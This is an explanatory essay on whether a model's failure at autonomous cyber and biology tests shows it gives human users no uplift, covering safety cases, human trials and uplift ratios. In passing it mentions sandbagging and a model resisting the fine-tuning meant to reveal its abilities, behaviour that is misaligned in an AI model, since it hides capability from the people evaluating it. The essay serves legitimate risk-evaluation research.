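# Why a model's failure at a harmful task alone does not show that it gives no uplift to human users

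## What uplift means and how models are tested for it

Before they release a new AI model, many developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In many of these tests, the model receives a task and some tools and works alone until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Suppose a model has to break into a simulated company network, move from machine to machine and retrieve a hidden file. It gets partway but never finds the file, and the developer reports that the model would be of little help to an attacker. The test measured what the model can do alone, but the developer's conclusion is about what a person could do with it. Researchers disagree about when that inference is sound.

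Some published evaluations treat a model's failures as evidence of low uplift, usually with qualifications. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Reflection AI gave Beam 50 hacking exercises, allowed up to 1,000 commands on each, and counted an exercise as solved only if Beam produced the exact answer. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy exercises and about half of the medium ones, but failed the single expert exercise and most of the long, multi-stage scenarios. The company calls those long scenarios a "meaningful proxy for cyber-offensive uplift", and it rated Beam's effect on cyber offence as "Limited". It based that rating partly on the failures, but also compared Beam with other open-weight models and considered the tools attackers already have and the benefit of open release to defenders. Still,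 its summary of the results describes Beam as "a capable assistant for standard, known-pattern exploitation" and not an autonomous operator, and a human attacker would be looking for an assistant.

Other evaluations more directly substitute tests of a model working alone for tests of how much it helps people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposed a "safety score" of 0.6 on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, as the warning line for uplift risk, and judged the risk from the models it covered to be manageable. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), defined uplift risk as AI acting as a force multiplier for human adversaries, but measured it using agents that worked without any human.

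### What counts as uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with a model, compared with what they could achieve using ordinary tools such as web search. Performance with only those ordinary tools is called the counterfactual baseline. Uplift is not a measure of what the model can do on its own. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance. A model that recites a dangerous fact gives no uplift if the person would have found the fact just as easily with a search engine.

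Measured uplift can change with the choice of baseline. Alongside its cyber tests, Reflection AI ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science background each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model, and nobody worked without a model. This design estimates what Beam would add if Kimi K3 were already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) calls this marginal risk, the degree to which a model raises risk beyond what is already within reach. The trial provides much less evidence about what either model adds to a search engine. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero, which limits the uplift they can have received on that scoring scheme. But one Kimi K3 user scored 56, and the trial cannot show how such a person would have done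 with web search and no model.

The gain can take several forms. In the starkest case, a person completes a task that was previously out of reach. Someone who already had some chance of succeeding may succeed more often, sooner, or for less money, and may use the time or money saved to make more attempts. Extra attempts matter a good deal in cyberattacks, where one attacker can try many targets.

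Evaluators do not all count the same forms of uplift. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as unable to uplift a technical non-expert if it does not raise that person to the level of a more capable class of attacker. By that test, a skilled criminal who carries out twice as many attacks in a week, at the same level of skill, has received no uplift. The paper acknowledges this gap and calls for a framework that also covers the scale and frequency of attacks. Meta's safety policy, as Zhang quotes it, does count savings. It refers to finding things for significantly less cost or time when expert teams would need a month or more to find them.

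Uplift also depends on the person, because a novice and a trained virologist start from different baselines and need different help. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found little agreement about what kind of attacker they had in mind. For biological and similar weapons, OpenAI's policy referred to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. For cyberattacks, the start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Several of the twelve, including Nvidia and Cohere, described no particular attacker in either field.

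### Tests in which the model works alone

An autonomous evaluation is a test in which a model, usually with tools, attempts a task without human help. Evaluators connect the model to software, often called a harness or scaffold, that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results so the model can choose its next step.

In cybersecurity, the usual task is a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a hacking exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, the flag, in the target system. CTF competitions have become the de facto benchmark for AI agents in security, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). CTFs are appealing partly because a program can score thousands of attempts quickly and unambiguously by checking whether the model found the flag.

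The same rule discards information about partial progress. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that a nearly complete attack chain earns no credit if the last step fails, and recommends partial credit. It also recommends moving from human-assisted to fully autonomous testing, because mixing the two makes comparisons between systems unreliable. This is sensible advice for ranking models, but estimating how much a model helps someone is a different task.

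Some evaluators already record intermediate progress. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on tasks that track how far a model gets in developing a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous leader among open-weight models, GLM-5.2, which scored 24%. Kimi K3 would have scored zero if the test had counted only the most severe outcome, control over what the target machine runs, because it never reached that outcome in 41 samples. The most capable models reached it in about half of their samples.

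The score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or repeated attempts. Repetition alone can raise the score a lot. On one computer-based biology task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but reached 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each target. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better represent what an attacker could manage, but many developers describe attackers too vaguely to settle the question.

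Goemans and colleagues say elicitation can fall short either because evaluators do too little of it or because the model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. They considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. They would require less elicitation effort for a test meant to represent a novice than for one meant to represent a well-funded team. Reflection AI acknowledges that it had not tuned Beam's harness for cyber work and that a better harness could raise the scores materially, though it doubts that the overall picture would change.

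Even with good elicitation, an autonomous evaluation leaves out the people who could help the model in a real attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed typical failures of AI agents in long simulated attacks: they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple errors without human intervention. It also described a real intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which an attacker used a developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort, and people stepped in only at critical decision points.

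Irregular, the company whose *CyScenarioBench* supplied the ten long scenarios in Beam's test, argues that the abilities these scenarios measure also enable a model to guide minimally skilled users through a complete attack. This claim is about models that succeed, so it does not establish what follows when a model fails.

### Tests in which people use the model

A human uplift trial compares the performance of people who have access to a model with that of people who do not. Researchers normally assign access at random, so that the two groups differ, on average, only in access. The people without access form the randomised control group, and researchers use their performance to estimate the counterfactual baseline. The trial gives an estimate of the difference between the groups with a confidence interval, a range of effects compatible with the data at a stated level of confidence. A small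 trial gives a wide interval, which may contain both zero and a large effect.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The trial set minimum and maximum levels of prior knowledge. For biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related life science, but could not have completed a major or minor in the subject. One group planned with only a search engine, and another used the model from the start. Members of a third group wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates help in creating a plan from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues call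 generative uplift, from help in improving an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

Panels of experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale, estimated its probability of success, and judged whether the whole plan would lead to the intended harm. A plan that fails at the final stage can therefore still earn credit for the earlier ones. By these measures, the trial confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field. Participants only produced plans, so the scores are expert opinions about what would have worked.

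Trials vary widely in size and quality. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, in fields from biosecurity to education. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed used random assignment. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Public studies of harmful tasks tend to be smaller. Of nine that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated in January 2026, only five had a published sample size, and the largest had 100 participants.

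The interviewees acknowledged several weaknesses in human trials. Real attackers do not volunteer, so the studies use students and professionals, who have different motives and less at stake. Control conditions range from basic web search to access to human experts, which makes it hard to compare uplift across studies. A developer may update the model partway through a study, and members of the control group can cheat by opening a chatbot in another window. Evaluators can rerun an automated test on a new model, but a human trial needs new participants each time.

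### Safety cases and the inability argument

Developers use test results to justify releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long used safety cases. For AI, Goemans and colleagues drafted a template that breaks a broad claim about cyber risk into claims narrow enough for test results to support.

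Their template makes an inability argument, the part of a safety case which claims that a model lacks the capability to cause the harm, even without safeguards. A developer can instead argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, or that the model would reliably behave well despite having the capability. Goemans and colleagues observed that developers in 2024 largely relied on inability arguments, sometimes without spelling them out. They considered inability the simplest and best understood option. Developers were also already running the capability tests that supply the evidence, while human uplift experiments were expensive and hard to do well. Inability arguments also suit open-weight models, because arguments that depend on safeguards are fragile when anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguards.

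The argument has since become harder to make for the most capable models. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out the next threshold. For less capable models, failure on tests still influences release decisions, as the Beam assessment shows.

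Inability arguments usually rest on a proxy task, a safe task on which evaluators expect performance to track performance on the harmful one. Evaluators treat failure on the proxy as a sign that the model could not help an attacker. Researchers disagree about how much such a failure shows when the model was working alone. Some think a model that fails after serious elicitation is unlikely to give much help to a person who knows less than it does. Others, including Vaccaro and colleagues, argue that evaluators have to test the person and the model together to measure uplift. Still others argue that the need for hands-on skill and access to materials limits misuse whatever the model can do.

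## The case that failing alone is good evidence of little uplift

### When the user only relays the model's output

Suppose a novice with no training in computer security wants to break into a company's network with a model's help. They cannot judge the model's advice, so they type in the commands it suggests, paste back the error messages and wait for the next suggestion. A harness, the software that runs the model's commands automatically, does the same job faster, makes no typing errors and keeps going for as long as the evaluator pays for it. If the model never gets in with a well-built harness, a novice using the same model probably won't either.

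Let H be a person's chance of success with ordinary tools, M the model's chance alone, and T the chance of the two together. Measured as a difference, uplift is T − H. A novice who only relays the model's output cannot raise T above M, so the uplift is at most M − H, and the novice has almost nothing to gain when M is close to zero. The ratio T/H can still be large. If H is one in 10,000 and M is one in 100, the model could make the novice a hundred times as likely to succeed.

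The bound depends on how the model compares with the novice, not with an expert. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that third-party testing found Grok 4's end-to-end offensive cyber ability to be below a human professional's. A model with that result could still be far more capable than a novice.

Some evidence suggests that untrained users add little to what a model can do alone. Goemans and colleagues thought that an attacker with technical skills might get more from a model by building an agent around it than by chatting with it, and agents have outscored human teams in some hacking competitions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says outside testers found that the model could save technically trained users time in biology and chemistry. It had minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained users, because its answers lacked detail and offered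 little beyond public sources.

The argument depends on the assumption that the person contributes nothing the agent lacks. This is most plausible for a novice working entirely on a computer, and much less plausible for a skilled user, who can correct the model's mistakes. In laboratory work, the assumption is false even for a novice, who can do physical tasks that the agent can't. The argument also depends on the evaluator's agent being as good as any that an attacker could build or download.

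### Abilities that rise and fall together

Even when the user has some skill, a model's failures may indicate how useful it is as an assistant. A good agent and a good adviser need many of the same abilities, such as knowing the field, diagnosing errors and judging what to try next. A model that cannot get past the first stage of an attack probably gives poor advice about the later stages.

Google relies on this kind of link when it tests models with multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. It assumes that a lower score is an indirect sign that the model is less likely to be able to help someone cause harm. Google describes the information in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. If so, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model with a high score may still be of little use to an attacker. A model that lacks necessary information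 cannot supply it, although the attacker may find it elsewhere.

Developers also use a stronger model's assessment to judge a weaker model. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google relied on its results for Gemini 3 Pro, because Flash was less capable and Pro had not reached any of the danger levels in Google's policy. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, because Sonnet 5 was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That threshold does not concern misuse, but the reasoning is the same. The inference is sensible when the stronger model's assessment is sound, but if that assessment missed a way of helping people, the weaker model's assessment misses it too.

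How far a model falls short also matters. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" by testing a model on component tasks and on easier versions of the dangerous task. The margin is the gap in difficulty between the tasks the model can do and, say, a cyberattack in the wild. The paper gives GPT-2, a weak early language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A test that gives no partial credit cannot measure the margin.

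The correlation argument therefore works only if the relevant abilities rise and fall together in the models under test. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* casts doubt on this by distinguishing the capabilities needed to solve isolated hacking tasks from those needed to sustain a whole intrusion. A whole intrusion also requires the attacker to chain many tasks, stay hidden and maintain a plan over several phases. A model could be poor at all three and still write good exploits for someone who is good at them. A high correlation across all models, from the weakest to the strongest, might also be a poor guide to two models near the danger level.

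### Inability arguments and conservative tests

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard structure of an inability argument. It has six premises:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, has identified strategies that users, AI systems or both could pursue if nobody restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
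3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability to do the proxy tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do them as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real attackers.

The second premise connects how a model performs alone to what a person could do with its help. In one of their examples, a terrorist asks chatbots for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon, and the matching proxy task is to score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The test doesn't involve a person, so the developer has to explain why a model that scores badly would be useless to the terrorist. Developers can strengthen the premise by choosing proxy tasks that match bottleneck steps, where the attacker would fail without the model. The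 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in cyber operations where AI could give meaningful uplift.

Clymer and colleagues give more attention to fine-tuning, because it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A developer can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed, but a failure might only reflect weak elicitation or sandbagging. They suggest that red-team members do the proxy tasks themselves, fine-tune the model on records of their work and test it again. If the model still fails, they consider this strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least by the methods in the demonstrations. They consider failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, to be weaker evidence. Reinforcement learning does not directly encourage intelligent exploration, so a model that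 never happens to succeed has little to learn from.

This procedure can give the model help that a novice could not, because a novice cannot train it on expert demonstrations. Evaluators can also offer hints, allow many attempts or set the danger level well below the performance that would worry them. If the model still fails, the developer can argue that an untrained person would not have supplied what it lacked.

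A model's failure is more informative the more attempts it has made. In its cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. If attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 26% after ten straight failures and about 1.5% after 200. Even at 1.5%, an attacker who tried 100 similar targets would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

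Whether that attacker is realistic depends on the kind of attack. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that people who previously couldn't mount complex attacks can still afford an operation costing $100 or even $1,000, so the expected cost per success matters more than the success rate. The success rate matters more to a state-backed group attacking one particular live system, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders or cause a political incident. Counting one success in 200 as a pass is conservative for that group, but it may be accurate for someone trying many targets.

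The weak point in all this is the fourth premise. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons why fine-tuning might fail to reveal an ability:

- The model might be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't contain.
- The training might not work properly.
- There might be too few demonstrations, or too little variety among them.
- A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training.

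They acknowledged in 2024 that researchers did not understand these assumptions well. Goemans and colleagues add that a state might have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private database of software flaws. Fine-tuning can show that a model is unable to finish a task, but it does not settle the second premise, because a person may need help with only part of the task.

Clymer and colleagues rated the maximum strength of such arguments as "strong", but thought they needed a large margin because later improvements in scaffolding might make a model dangerous. They rated the arguments' scalability as "weak" because highly capable systems would probably pass some of the tests. This has begun to happen with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's 2026 assessment of the model, it had saturated many concrete evaluations, so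 Anthropic had to rely more on judgement.

### Testing every version

Developers change their models often, and they can rerun automated tests on each new version. During development, Google tested multiple versions of Gemini 3 Pro, including the final one, on its cyber challenges. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), evaluators may run lighter versions of their tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that an updated model remains below the danger levels. The framework also sets alert thresholds below the most serious of those levels, to give warning before a model reaches them.

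Human trials can take months, so they are harder to fit into this schedule. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro's biological risk, it used preliminary results from a randomised trial of novices doing physical laboratory work, but the Google model in that trial was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who waited for a new trial of every version might never have current results, whereas an automated test can at least show whether something has changed.

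Comparing automated scores across versions gives evidence about uplift only if the relation between the score and the help people receive stays roughly constant. A new version might give clearer explanations or ask users better questions, and so become a better assistant, with no change in its score as an agent. Running the test more often would reduce the random error in the score but would not reveal this improvement.

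### What developers have concluded from failed tests

In its cyber assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, Google used the model's failure when working alone to rule out a misuse threshold called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this threshold, one of Google's critical capability levels (CCLs), if it provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To decide what would count, Google had studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated the cost of each phase of an attack and how much of the phase AI might automate.

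Google then used two sets of challenges. The first tested individual bottleneck tasks, such as developing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and 12 of its 50 challenges were hard. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Two of the 11 solutions used unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges without the shortcuts. This result put the model above the alert threshold. The second set simulated full multi-stage attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of its 13 challenges from start to finish. Google wrote that these preliminary results "confirm that Gemini 3 Pro is still below the CCL".

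Google's own reasoning gives grounds to question whether its conclusion follows from the score. It called its challenges a "proxy for uplift capability" because it believed that fully or partially automating key skills would make sophisticated attacks cheaper. Solving 11 of 12 hard bottleneck tasks looks like partial automation. The model failed all 13 full attacks, so it could not automate a whole attack in those tests, but those failures don't measure how much money or time it would save a person who used it for the parts it could do.

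Google's claim is also narrower than "no uplift". Cybersecurity experts reviewed the results before deciding whether the model had reached the level, and Google kept its cyber safeguards in place. Outside testers ran their own evaluations and found that the model was faster than human baselines on certain tasks. Google took the same position on the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing that it had reached the alert threshold but not "the levels of uplift required for the CCL", according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. By July 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash was shipping with enhanced safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*.

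OpenAI has used autonomous failure to separate two levels of danger. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. OpenAI placed them below its highest level, Critical, but still treated them as High and added safeguards. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that skilled researchers at OpenAI used a version made for security work to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which an attacker could have chained to escape the browser's protective sandbox. Nobody measured what those researchers would have found without the model, so this is not an estimate of uplift, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decision to treat models that failed the autonomous test as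 dangerous in human hands.

Anthropic has said explicitly that a model can miss a threshold and still provide uplift. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because the threshold is so high. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The previous wording referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, though Anthropic describes the change as a clarification.

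Anthropic also does not base that judgement on automated failures alone. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that the company used both human-run and automated evaluations, and highlights its reliance on the human-intensive ones. Anthropic has also added protections without first establishing that a model was dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons.

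## The case that the person and the model must be tested together

### What an end-to-end failure leaves out

A model fails an end-to-end task if it fails at any step, and the score does not show which steps it failed. This matters for uplift because a person gains from a model that succeeds at steps where they would have failed, even if it does badly at all the others.

Suppose a task has five independent steps. A person with some training has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of the first four, but only a 0.05 chance at the fifth, which is the bottleneck. A model has a 0.3 chance at each of the first four steps and a 0.6 chance at the fifth. The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the five probabilities.

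| | Each of steps 1–4 | Step 5 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.3% |
| Model alone | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5% |
| Each step goes to whichever is better at it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |

An evaluator who gave this model ten attempts at the whole task would have a 95% chance of seeing no successes. But if the person does the first four steps and the model does the fifth, they succeed twelve times as often as the person would alone. The bound on a novice who only relays the model's output doesn't apply, because this person does four steps that the model usually gets wrong.

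Another model could have the same overall score and be useless to this person. Suppose it succeeds at each of the first four steps with probability 0.9 and at the fifth with probability 0.0074. It also completes the whole task 0.5% of the time, but it is no better than the person at any step. Even with the best division of labour, the pair would succeed only 3.3% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the end-to-end scores could not tell the two models apart.

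The example is idealised because it assumes that the steps are independent, that each step goes to the person or the model, whichever is better at it, and that handing work over causes no delay or errors.

The assumption that the steps are independent matters least. A well-defended target might be harder at every step, so that failures tend to occur together. But if the success rate at each step stays the same, the person and model together complete the task at least 20% of the time, because their chances of failing at the five steps add up to only 80%. The person alone cannot exceed 5%, their success rate at the hardest step, so the model makes success at least four times as likely.

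A poor division of labour does more damage. If the person gave the model one step chosen at random, they would succeed about 9% of the time. If they gave it all five, they would succeed 0.5% of the time, which is worse than working alone. The handover can also fail, for instance because the person misunderstands the model's output. If it failed half the time, the pair's success rate would fall to 20%. It would have to fail eleven times in twelve to cancel the gain.

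The probabilities are invented, but an experiment with programmers produced a similar pattern. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used coding tasks designed to be too hard for a person or a model working alone. The tasks combined vague requirements, which models handled poorly, with tedious coding, which slowed people down. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, passed 0.67% of 450 tasks. Each of 45 participants then did two tasks unaided and two with a coding assistant. They succeeded in 17 of 90 attempts (18.9%) unaided and 28 of 90 (31.1%) with the assistant. On the hardest tasks, the model alone passed none, while people succeeded in 2 of 30 attempts unaided and 7 of 30 with the assistant.

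The gain is far smaller than in the invented example, and the participants were students and recent graduates doing ordinary software work. Luo and colleagues also rejected any type of task on which a leading model succeeded more than 10% of the time. Their experiment therefore shows that a model that scores near zero alone can raise people's success rate, but not how often this happens. They acknowledge that better models may eventually do the same tasks alone.

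### When failure does rule out uplift

Let p be the person's chance of completing a step and m the model's. If the person has some chance at every step and the pair divides the work perfectly, the pair is more likely to succeed than the person alone whenever m is greater than p at one or more steps. The model's failure therefore implies no uplift only if m is no greater than p at any step, which in practice means that the model fails wherever the person needs help. An overall score of zero does not establish this. If the model never got past the first step, the evaluator has no direct evidence of how it would do at the others.

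Testing the person and the model together matters less when the person has no chance at several steps. If they cannot do two of the steps, the model must succeed at both for the pair to complete the task. Inferring no uplift from the model's failure when tested alone is therefore safer for a novice who needs help throughout than for a skilled user who is stuck on one step.

The model must also not save the person time or money. Suppose the person's success rate per attempt stays at 3.3%, but the model lets them make 20 attempts in the time 10 would have taken. Their chance of at least one success rises from 28% to 49%. Finally, the evaluators must have fully elicited the model's abilities. If they measured m at 0.02 but an attacker with better tools can raise it to 0.6, they can't use their test to estimate what the attacker gains.

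Evaluators can check part of this by testing steps separately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate measures of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, carrying out physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise. Evaluators could then see where a model does better than a given kind of person.

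Even step-by-step tests can miss some of the help a model gives. The calculation above assigns each step to either the person or the model, but they can also work on a step together. A model that cannot find a bug in a program may still suggest an idea that helps the person find it.

There is some evidence that a model can help people with tasks it fails alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with a model. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, looked at the questions that the model could not answer alone and found that people did significantly better on them with the model than without it. The gain also varied less between models than one might expect. Riedl and Weidmann found that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage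 points and that Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and weaker model, raised it by 23. Both models date from 2024, and answering test questions is very different from carrying out an attack. Some of the gain may also come from better elicitation, since a model that fails a question when tested alone may answer it when a user rephrases it.

These results mean that the requirement about steps must be stricter. The person must be no more likely to complete each step with the model's help than without it, whether or not the model could do the step alone. This is a claim about uplift itself, so evaluators cannot observe it without testing a person. They can reasonably assume it for a very weak model such as GPT-2, which has little to offer at any step, but not for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which did well on bottleneck tasks despite failing the full attacks.

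### Testing the person, the model and the pair

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study have at least three conditions:

- **Person alone.** People or teams do the tasks with ordinary tools but no AI.
- **Model alone.** The model attempts the same tasks by itself.
- **Both.** People do the tasks with the model, through the interface they would have in real life.

Testing the model alone as well helps researchers tell whether the pair's result came from collaboration or from the person passing on the model's nearly complete solution. Many studies leave out this test and compare only assisted with unassisted people. Riedl and Rosas object that such comparisons cannot show whether the model replaces the person's effort or adds to it.

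Vaccaro and colleagues define two ratios. H is again the person's performance alone, AI is the model's, and HAI is that of the two together:

U = HAI / H

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The uplift ratio, U, compares the performance of the person and the model working together with that of the person alone. The synergy ratio, S, compares their joint performance with that of whichever of the two does better alone. An autonomous evaluation measures only the model's performance alone, which is not enough to calculate either ratio.

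U can be large even when S is below 1. Suppose a person alone succeeds 2% of the time, a model alone 50%, and the two together 40%, because the person sometimes overrides good advice. S is 0.8, since the pair does worse than the model alone. But U is 20, which matters more for misuse because the person succeeds 20 times as often with the model as without it.

Real examples tend to be less dramatic. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In three of the seven, the clinicians and the AI together outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The table compares two of these studies with the earlier examples.

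| Case | H | AI | HAI | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: person overrides good advice | 2% | 50% | 40% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Invented: five-step task | 3.3% | 0.5% | 39% | 12 | 12 |
| Coding tasks (Luo and colleagues) | 18.9% | 0.67% | 31.1% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Heart traces (Campagner and colleagues) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Spinal X-rays (Campagner and colleagues) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

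If a model fails an autonomous test and the person would have done better, S equals U, so any uplift is also synergy. This gives defenders of the inference an argument, because pairs usually do worse than the better partner alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the pair fell 0.35 standard deviations below the better partner. An earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), had found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. In the newer data, people also gained a lot from AI that was stronger than they were, but not from weaker AI.

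The last finding does support treating a weak solo score as a sign of low uplift, but it is an average, and the studies varied so much that Vaccaro and colleagues caution against applying it to any particular case. The finding is also hard to square with *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reports that pairs did beat the better partner when people were stronger than the AI. That paper argues that researchers underestimate what pairs can achieve because they neglect how people learn to work with AI. An attacker could learn this by practising with a model for months.

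Campagner and colleagues explain why a model's accuracy on its own is an unreliable guide to how much it helps a person. They consider yes-or-no judgements and, in the simplest case, assume that when the person and the model agree, the pair keeps that answer. The person's gain is then the share of cases in which the model's right answer replaces their wrong one, minus the share in which its wrong answer replaces their right one. This calculation does not include the model's overall accuracy, so even a fairly inaccurate model can help someone who follows its advice mainly when they would have been wrong.

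In the study of heart traces, the clinicians replaced a wrong answer with the AI system's right one 71 times and a right answer with its wrong one only 12 times, so they did better with the system than without it. But they stuck to a wrong answer 102 times when the system was right and correctly overruled it only 71 times, so they did worse than the system would have done alone.

### Where the uplift ratio misleads

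U becomes unstable when H is close to zero, as it is for many novices. If H is exactly zero and the assisted person has any success, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that warrants the highest level of scrutiny, because someone who could not do the task alone can now do it with help.

In a trial, however, H is an estimate, and a control group with no successes does not prove that the true chance is zero. Suppose the model makes no difference and everyone has a 2% chance of success. A trial with 50 people in each group would still produce an infinite U about 23% of the time, because by chance nobody in the control group succeeded and somebody in the other group did. If two assisted people succeed, a single success in the control group lowers U from infinity to 2. An infinite U also doesn't show how likely assisted people are to succeed, since it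 is the same whether they succeed half the time or once in a million attempts.

The ratio is limited for capable attackers. If a group already succeeds 30% of the time, U cannot exceed about 3.3. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that states may receive less relative uplift because they start from a high baseline, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. A group that goes from 30% to 60% has a U of only 2 but gains 30 percentage points, while a novice who goes from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 has a U of 100 but gains about a tenth of a percentage point.

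Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by using a difference instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines uplift as a difference in risk, measured in expected damage. A difference stays finite when H is zero and gives weight to improvements by people who were already dangerous. But to calculate expected damage, experts must estimate quantities that no trial can measure.

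The ratio also depends on how evaluators measure performance. Vaccaro and colleagues favour it partly because it has no units and so allows comparisons between studies that use different measures. The five-step task shows the risk in such comparisons. For the same person and model, U is 12 if evaluators count completed tasks, but 1.15 if they count the average number of steps done correctly. The person averages 3.65 correct steps out of five alone and 4.2 with the model.

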